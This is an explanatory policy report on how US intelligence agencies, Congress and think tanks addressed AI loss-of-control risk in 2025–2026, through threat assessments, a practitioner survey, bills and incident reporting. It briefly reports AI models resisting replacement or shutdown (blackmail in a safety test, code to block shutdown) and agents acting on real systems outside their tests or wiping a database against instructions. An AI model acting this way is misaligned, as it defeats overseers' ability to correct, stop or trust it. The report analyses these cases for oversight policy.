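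The agencies addressed their warning to business leaders and asked them to put cyber resilience first. An executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also included measures on distributing repairs for software flaws. These steps would also give some protection against loss of control, because an AI agent that attacks a hospital without anyone's instructions needs a way in, as a criminal does, and repairing a flaw blocks both. They would help less if the hospital had given the agent access to its records. The advice is also meant for possible victims, but if the worry is that a developer cannot control its own model, the developer needs the instructions.

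### The summer incidents and the House report

In July and August 2026 it emerged that AI agents under test had acted on real computer systems outside their tests. This happened without anyone outside the developers misusing a model. People could still stop the agents, so the incidents do not meet the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, they involved real organisations, whereas much of the earlier evidence came from laboratories.

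The March assessment and the June warning came too early to mention the incidents. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*, published on 31 August 2026, came late enough to do so. Neither its discussion of emerging technologies nor its recommendation on AI risks cites the incidents or describes an AI system that evades its operators.

AI was only one of the report's subjects. The House Intelligence Committee had spent a year on a bipartisan review of how well the government had carried out the reforms that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and whether the intelligence agencies were ready for the next 25 years. The 9/11 Commission had blamed the attacks partly on a "failure of imagination", because officials had not seriously considered that terrorists might use airliners as weapons. According to IANS (2026), the committee's chairman, Rick Crawford,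 said the country could not repeat that failure and that the next strategic attack might not involve hijacked planes.

Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins, applied the phrase to AI in his testimony. He said that officials before 2001 had dismissed a threat that "did not fit existing categories", and that nobody had pieced together what the different agencies knew. He argued that AI was a similar challenge because it was advancing faster than government could adapt and the most important data came from private companies.

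His description fits loss of control very well, because the danger belongs to no established category of enemy and the people most likely to notice the first signs work for the companies that build the models. But directly after quoting him, the committee turned to adversaries, who can use AI to run sophisticated cyber operations, produce propaganda quickly and gather information in minutes. When Elise Stefanik, who co-chaired the review, asked about hostile actors, Buchanan himself said that the United States should keep its lead in AI and deny the technology to China.

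The eleventh of the committee's 20 recommendations is about "black swan" risks from AI, meaning events that almost nobody expected. The committee's example is a terrorist who uses a language model to build a biological weapon, though officials have worried about terrorists with such weapons since at least 2001, and Gladstone had made the same point about AI two years before. When the committee writes that this use of a model is "difficult to fully control", it means that developers struggle to control their customers, and by "rogue actor" it means a person.

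The committee recommends that agencies and policymakers consider carefully how to keep AI tools from such people, and concedes that there is no single approach. It is more specific about the government's own use of AI, and asks for rigorous testing and human oversight. Those safeguards would help catch an intelligence agency's AI tool that goes wrong, though the committee does not explain what they are meant to guard against. Three other recommendations mention AI, all about using or funding it: in information-sharing systems, in classification decisions, and among a range of new technologies that Congress should pay for.

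Gizmodo asked what the committee itself might be failing to imagine. The question is fair, because the committee's report contains good advice on avoiding such failures. It quotes the 9/11 Commission's view that government should find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". In practice, this meant having analysts play the enemy and draw up warning signs for attacks that had not yet happened. The Institute for Security and Technology had drawn up warning signs for loss of control in February. The committee could have recommended that an agency do the same without taking a view on whether rogue AI was likely.

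It also describes two intelligence failures from 2009 that are relevant to AI. Before an army major killed 13 people at Fort Hood, reports indicated that he had been in contact with a known terrorist in Yemen, but not every agency had that information. Before a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had access to the relevant reports but failed to connect them. Better sharing would have helped in the first case but not in the second. With AI, some warning signs will stay inside companies unless someone requires the companies to report them. Others are already public, in developers' own incident reports and published tests, and the agencies need an analyst whose job is to connect them.

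### Existing threats, made larger

Ken Klippenstein, a journalist who covers the national security agencies, argues that they see AI as magnifying existing threats. The House committee's statement that advanced models "amplify existing risks, most prominently in the terrorism space" supports his view. Defense One similarly found that the Annual Threat Assessment treats AI more as a force that shapes the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists than as a threat of its own.

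The practical argument for this approach is that every existing threat already has an office responsible for it. If AI makes bioweapons easier to build, the people who work on bioweapons can start immediately, without waiting for the government to decide who is in charge. Before Gladstone found a willing bureau at the State Department, many officials had told its founders that AI risk was another team's job. But an office that asks how AI changes its work will not find the risk of an AI system acting on its own against its overseers, because that risk is not a larger version of any threat the agencies were already watching.

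Others think the agencies have simply been slow. Buchanan saw a lack of urgency among policymakers. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that former officials at the same hearing, on 21 July 2026, said American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal AI technology and needed to put more resources into protecting the companies. Seven weeks after the hearing, NSA (2026) announced a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about Chinese companies that were "distilling" American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which copies much of the other model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

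Both views can be true, but they lead to different expectations. If the agencies are only slow, they should get to loss of control eventually, and the summer incidents should have sped them up. If they see AI as something that magnifies known threats, they will keep assessing it as part of those threats. Their publications between March and September fit Klippenstein's view better, covering first AI in war and cybercrime, then faster hacking, then theft by China. Even the people who complained about slowness wanted quicker work on espionage, a threat the agencies have always recognised. But six months is a short period to judge from, and classified assessments may look different.

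This may be partly because of where the agencies get their information. The committee reports that over 60 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief draw at least partly on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a surveillance programme that collects the messages of foreigners outside the United States. The programme might reveal that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, but analysts cannot use it to target engineers in San Francisco. There are good reasons not to let spies read American companies' email, but the agencies end up knowing least about the country where most of the leading developers are. The committee noticed a similar problem in counterterrorism, where one witness called it "a dangerous anachronism" that the main analytic centre cannot act against domestic terrorists.

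The committee's advice on foreign campaigns could also be adapted to loss of control. It wants analysts to look for patterns among many small actions instead of waiting for one large event, because a hostile state may make gains that each seem minor. Loss of control may also develop gradually, as the Institute for Security and Technology argued. Analysts who already collect small incidents to check whether China directed them could keep a separate list of incidents that nobody directed.

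Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, publicly raised the risk of loss of control in October 2025, five months before Gabbard's testimony. In his annual speech on threats, he said that MI5 also had to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control, and added that he was not predicting Hollywood film plots. He was far less ambiguous than Gabbard because he named the evasion of control itself. A speech commits a service to much less than a formal assessment does, and McCallum gave no estimate of the risk. But he briefly distinguished it from the threats posed by terrorists and hostile states, and his American counterparts could have done the same.

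### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force works under Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence by the autumn. It first met on 15 October 2026 and has a 120-day deadline, which falls in early 2027. A commissioned report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and the plans also include notices about AI incidents.

The first two subjects also appear in the June warning and the House report, and both are mostly about misuse. "Model control" could mean whether people can correct and stop a model, which would make loss of control a separate subject alongside two established threats. It could also mean control over who gets a model, through export controls or protection against theft, and the agencies' advisory on distillation shows that they were thinking about this. "Accountability" fits either meaning. The report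 could deal with both, but if it covers only access, a company could follow all its advice and still be unable to stop its own model.

One advantage of putting the Director of National Intelligence in charge is that Congress created the post after 2001 to make separate agencies pool what they know. AI incidents require this too, since signs of one might reach the FBI, the NSA and an electricity company at the same time. But the House committee thinks the director is still too weak for this. It writes that most of the agencies continue to work within their own cultures, and that the director has limited ability to bring them together without meaningful control over their budgets. It recommends joint centres organised around particular threats. The Super Intelligence Force could become one for AI if the agencies lend it people who understand the models, but the government has few such people.

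The choice of Clayton also affects what the force is likely to learn. His office advises the president on intelligence and has little to do with how American companies test their products. If the force treats loss of control as another subject for intelligence reporting, it may learn a great deal about Chinese laboratories but rely on American ones to volunteer information. A regulator would learn more about American laboratories and less about Chinese ones.

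The incident notices could be the most useful part of the plan. If an AI agent got out of a test at one company, a quick notice would let a hospital or power company that uses the same agent restrict the agent's access that day. Officials could also learn early that an attack might have no government behind it, which RAND's players took a week of game time to learn. For this to work, companies need a rule on what they must report and how soon, with a threshold well below a national disaster.

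Secrecy may be the harder problem. The House committee says the agencies still classify too much and that warnings often fail to reach state and local officials in time. A classified notice about a runaway agent would not help the engineer who has to disconnect it. Someone also has to notice the incident first, and the committee points out that Chinese hackers were inside American infrastructure for years before the government found them.

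## What security practitioners believe and what entered law and policy

The official assessments of 2026 contained little about loss of control, yet many people who have served in the same agencies think it fairly likely. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 national security practitioners more than 70 questions on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. IST had drawn up warning signs for loss of control in February. Some of this concern has also reached laws, bills and presidential orders, but it is much harder to show that any of the reports caused this.

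### What the practitioners answered

IST sent 350 invitations and collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Of the 111 people who completed the survey, 87 percent serve or have served in the US government, with a median service of ten years. Of these, 47 percent have worked at the Defense Department, 36 percent at the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. They include former under secretaries and retired generals.

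| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top three threats from AI to national security | Misuse by adversaries 72%; automated disinformation 51%; security flaws in AI systems 39%; humans gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
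| Chance of extinction caused by AI within 50 years | A majority said below 1% |
| Arrival of AGI-like systems | Median 2032; 80% of respondents expected them by 2035 |
| Speed or safety in AI development | 38% balanced; 32% leaned towards safety; 29% leaned towards speed |

The ranking of threats resembles that of the intelligence agencies, with misuse well ahead. The item about ceding agency is close to what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls erosion of control. Respondents could choose only three threats, so someone who left out ceding agency may still think it likely.

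Ninety-six percent of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which was also the 2021 commission's firmest rule. Only 10 percent wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, although the leading laboratories are trying to build such systems. About three-quarters thought testing and evaluation would be effective against catastrophic risks, a larger share than for any other measure.

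In written answers, respondents complained that no framework exists for acting on a sign of lost control. IST's own five-level scale does not provide one, because most of its levels have no matching response. Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and 39 percent were sceptical.

### How IST worded the control question

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published the results of the control question but not its exact wording. In the report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it as the probability that "AI operates outside human control". IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it", which makes the outcome much narrower. A coding agent that wipes a database against instructions has briefly operated outside human control, but people can still regain it.

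The other answers suggest that many respondents had something milder than a permanent catastrophe in mind. Eighty-seven percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of AI outside human control within ten years, but only 26 percent gave at least that chance of a catastrophe with ten million deaths, over a period more than twice as long. If the same people answered both questions, at least 61 percent put the chance of losing control at 10 percent or more and the chance of the catastrophe below 10 percent. They may have been thinking of recoverable incidents, or of a gradual handover of decisions to AI that kills few people. Respondents may also have understood the question differently from one another, which could explain the wide spread of answers.

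IST then overstated several results. According to the press release, 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape control within ten years. But 33 percent was the median probability, so half the respondents gave that figure or more. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape control, which a median of 33 percent does not support. Even the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, was more careful than IST's own publicity.

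The claim that a majority already see more risk than they would accept is weaker than it looks. Only 56 people gave concrete answers on both the chance of catastrophe and the highest chance society should accept. Of these, 25 (45 percent) chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and 9 (16 percent) chose the same range for both. IST adds the two groups together to get 61 percent "at or above" the limit. But someone who chose 1 to 5 percent for both might believe the risk is 2 percent and accept 4. The 25 people whose risk estimates were clearly above their limits are less than a quarter of the whole sample.

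The finding on recovery also comes from a smaller group, because only the 42 of 111 respondents who took the optional cybersecurity section were eligible to answer. IST reports that 48 percent thought the chance of regaining control over a system that had exceeded its limits "depends entirely on implementation", and that 26 percent doubted it was possible or had little confidence in it. None was highly confident, which is notable because these respondents know the field.

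### The sample, the funder and the dates

IST recruited through its professional networks and asked respondents to suggest others, so its convenience sample doesn't represent national security staff in general. Ninety-three percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who think rogue AI is a distraction had little reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the survey, even for the $150 IST offered.

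About 97 respondents, or 87 percent of the 111 who took part, gave at least a 10 percent chance of AI outside human control. If none of the 239 invitees who did not take part would have said the same, the share among all 350 would be 28 percent. The true share is surely higher than that, but these answers don't show how much higher.

The Future of Life Institute, which helped write the 2020 comments to the commission, supported the survey and was a partner in the wider project. The *AI Risk Barometer* page of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) lists "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" among the harms the project was meant to study. In October 2025, the month the project began, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST states that its supporters do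 not determine its conclusions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in such surveys, helped refine the questions. The Future of Life Institute's position is still a reason to read the wording closely, so the missing text of the control question is a real omission.

The survey's timing probably affected the answers in both directions. IST opened the survey just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model, which may have raised estimates. The survey closed six days before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Respondents who had read about AI agents breaking into another company's systems would presumably have given higher estimates, so a repeat of the survey would be more informative than the original.

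Despite these limits, the survey is good evidence that a substantial group of people with government experience do not regard loss of control as science fiction. If official assessments leave it out, it is unlikely to be because officials have never heard of it.

### Words on control in official texts

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI already listed "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception among the abilities that could make an advanced model dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The later texts differ widely in legal force.

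| Text | What it provides on control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Tests of whether models can "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" | Biden policy; Trump issued his own memorandum in June 2026 |
| California Senate Bill 53, 2025 | Developers must identify and report loss of control as a "critical safety incident" | State law |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Federal evaluation of the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios | Bill, not law |
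| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | A Pentagon committee to plan for AI up to and including AGI | Law since December 2025 |
| House defence bill for fiscal 2027 | A reporting programme for AI incidents in the Pentagon | Passed by the House; unfinished in early October 2026 |

In the 2024 memorandum, Biden assigned the tests to the AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The tests were also to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability to automate the development of other dangerous models. The last of these resembles the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote about five months later. Companies' participation was voluntary. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from the President's decisions on nuclear weapons.

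The Trump administration's texts lean towards speed. In the June 2026 memorandum, the administration told the Pentagon to adopt advanced models faster and to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. That directive contains the Pentagon's main rules on human judgement over the use of force, so the rewrite could strengthen or weaken them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which adopts the researchers' term "alignment" but treats imperfect alignment as a risk worth taking: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

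The AI Futures Steering Committee is the only measure in federal law that directly addresses AI beyond current systems. Congress made it responsible for a policy on evaluating, adopting and governing such AI and reducing its risks. Its report is due by the end of January 2027. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see the committee as another part of the push for adoption. Its remit is wide enough to include loss of control, but it could also spend most of its time on how to buy AGI.

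Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in their AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy assess the likelihood of loss of control and other AI incidents. The bill's definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues reprint, lists seven alternatives, any one of which is enough. They include a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" and one that pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend. They also include a system that merely "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would cover the wiped database and probably many chatbot errors. Only the last alternative mentions harm to humanity. An agency that applied this definition literally would have far too many cases to study.

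The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This version would set up a programme to identify, track and fix AI problems across the Pentagon, from development to use in the field. If an agent ignored a stop command, an engineer could report it without first proving that it was misaligned. The programme would not cover AI companies' tests that are unrelated to the Pentagon, and the summer's incidents began in such tests.

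The Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would keep AI out of any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. The committee's bill would also create a department-wide system for using AI agents and authorise a new military command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The Senate failed to open debate on the bill on 14 July, partly because of a dispute over Iran. On 6 October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still advising both armed services committees on the bill, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

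### What would show that a report had an effect

Four kinds of evidence could connect a report to an official text: shared wording, adopted proposals, testimony, and people who moved from one institution to another. Shared wording is convincing only if it is unusual, since anyone might write "human oversight". An adopted proposal is better evidence the more unusual its details are. Testimony shows that legislators heard an idea, and a former think-tank researcher can bring one into government, but neither shows that anyone acted on it. The report must also have come out before the text was drafted.

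California provides the clearest example of a report that affected legislation. Stix and colleagues note that loss of control appeared in the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* before it appeared in Senate Bill 53, a state law on the same subject. The governor had commissioned the report, and the legislature passed the bill a few months after the report came out. None of the reports written for the federal security establishment has such a short and well-documented path to a statute.

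Shared wording provides little evidence that Gladstone's action plan influenced law and policy. The definition of loss of control in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has no distinctive phrase in common with Gladstone's, and it covers far weaker systems. RAND's definition shares the word "oversight" with the bill, but this is weak evidence of influence. The 2023 executive order cannot have taken its phrase about evading control from Gladstone's plan, because Biden signed the order four months before the date on the plan. Gladstone had been briefing officials since 2021, so it could have influenced the order that way, but there is no good evidence that it did.

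Gladstone's proposals have had little more success. None of the texts in the table creates the licensing agency Gladstone proposed or bans training above a threshold. The informal licensing of June 2026 has a similar effect to such an agency, but the administration applied it to particular models and did not use Gladstone's tiers. IST did take up indications and warning, which Gladstone had also recommended, but both could have taken this long-established method directly from the intelligence agencies.

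The 2021 commission has a stronger claim to have influenced policy, but only with its proposal on human control of nuclear launch decisions. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review publicly committed to such control in 2022, and Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. These steps match the proposal and came in the right order. But the commission was restating existing policy, and arms control experts had asked for the same thing, so the government might well have taken these steps without the report. The proposal also addresses only the decisions people delegate to a machine, so it would not help if a machine took control without authorization.

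RAND has the strongest evidence that testimony influenced the law. In March 2025, Jim Mitre told a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee about an AGI that escapes control. That committee is one of the two that write the defence act, which nine months later ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for AGI. But Mitre had suggested a checklist for the National Defense Strategy, not a new committee, and many others were talking to Congress about AGI that year. His testimony may have contributed, but the evidence does not establish that it did.

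The House's incident programme has a similar connection to the Center for a New American Security, which asked the government to define and investigate AI incidents in November 2025, seven months before the House Armed Services Committee approved the programme. But Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets much of the bill as an attempt by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Legislators who distrust the Pentagon would want incident reports from it even if they knew nothing about loss of control.

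*Superintelligence Strategy* has the least evidence of influence on law and policy. The table includes no text in which a government threatens to sabotage a foreign AI project or accepts that a rival might sabotage an American one. Governments are unlikely to announce such a policy in a statute, so its absence is only weak evidence against the paper's influence, but that influence remains unproven.

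### Eric Schmidt, Jason Matheny and the movement of people

Eric Schmidt connects several of these documents. He chaired the 2021 commission, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work with some of the same staff, and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. He also wrote a book about AI with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt warned in December 2025 that advances in reasoning, autonomy and accessibility could together produce systems able to "undermine human controls".

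Schmidt's reports are a poor example of one report influencing the next, because they disagree. In 2021 the commission presented general AI as a promising field of research. Four years later Schmidt named loss of control as one of three main dangers. He may have brought access to officials and a concern with great-power rivalry from the first report to the second, but the concern about control must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from his co-authors Dan Hendrycks and Kissinger, or from watching the technology improve.

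Jason Matheny has held posts in even more of these institutions. He directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research office and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, which published Arnold and Toner's *AI Accidents*. He was one of the fifteen commissioners, worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and became president of RAND in 2022. RAND published its work on AGI, extinction and emergency planning after he took over.

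Under Matheny, RAND also had the best-documented influence on an official text. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft Biden's executive order, in particular the rule requiring developers to report on their most powerful models. Their part in the drafting is much stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between two documents. RAND's studies of loss of control could not have influenced the order, however, because they all came after it. The staff's influence lasted only until Trump revoked the order.

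Matheny knew the argument about misaligned AI well, having earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. The commission still gave the argument almost no space, which shows that having an informed commissioner is not enough to get a subject covered. A commissioner needs the agreement of fourteen others, whereas the head of an institution can decide what his researchers work on.

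The movement of people also makes the reports less independent than they look. Mauro notes that Mitre gave the keynote speech at the launch of IST's survey, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI and to Scale AI, Wang's former company. When an official hears the same warning from RAND, IST and the Center for AI Safety, it is somewhat weaker evidence than three independent warnings would be, because these people read each other's work and speak at each other's events.

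### Incidents, laboratories' warnings and lobbying

Incidents prompted the quickest official reactions. Within two weeks of OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, members of a House subcommittee asked the company for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. No report discussed here drew a comparable response as quickly. But these were inquiries into one company, and they may not lead to new rules.

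OpenAI's disclosure did not prompt the AI incident programme in the House bill. The House passed the bill one day after the disclosure, but the House Armed Services Committee had already approved the programme on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The same bill included a framework for deploying AI models faster, so the committee apparently saw incident reporting as part of adopting AI rather than a reason to delay it.

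The Hawley–Blumenthal bill matches the laboratories' own warnings more closely than it matches any of the reports. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had tried to blackmail a person in a safety test to avoid being replaced. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a test that year in which an OpenAI model wrote code to block its own shutdown. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September, and its definition includes subverting shutdown mechanisms. They were probably describing behaviour they had seen in the news, although the timing alone cannot prove it.

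A company's conduct had an even clearer effect in 2026. Anthropic's contract negotiations with the Pentagon broke down because the company would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Within a few months, members of Congress introduced three bills to write those limits into law, including Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act. This case satisfies the test better than most of the reports do, because the bills repeated specific limits soon after a public dispute over them. Like the commission's nuclear rule, the bills mainly limit what the military may ask AI to do.

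Warnings from AI laboratories have not been enough by themselves to produce federal disclosure standards for AI safety. The Council on Foreign Relations lists such warnings going back to 2023 and found that the United States still had no such standards in early 2026. Companies may also weaken their warnings by continuing to build the systems they warn about.

Lobbying is hard to separate from the other causes because the same groups appear at several stages. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, the Future of Life Institute describes testifying to the Senate and briefing the House AI task force and leaders of agencies and Congress. It advised the commission in 2020, and in 2026 it paid for survey evidence that security officials are worried, which its staff then called a "wake up call for policymakers". This is ordinary advocacy and does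 not make the evidence false, but a legislator who cites the survey may be responding to a campaign as much as to the officials who answered it.

Other groups were still trying to change the defence bill in October, including the Center for American Progress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The final act could help distinguish between these explanations. If Congress extends incident reporting from the Pentagon's systems to developers' own tests, the summer's incidents will be the most likely reason, because the programme the House committee approved in June did not cover those tests.
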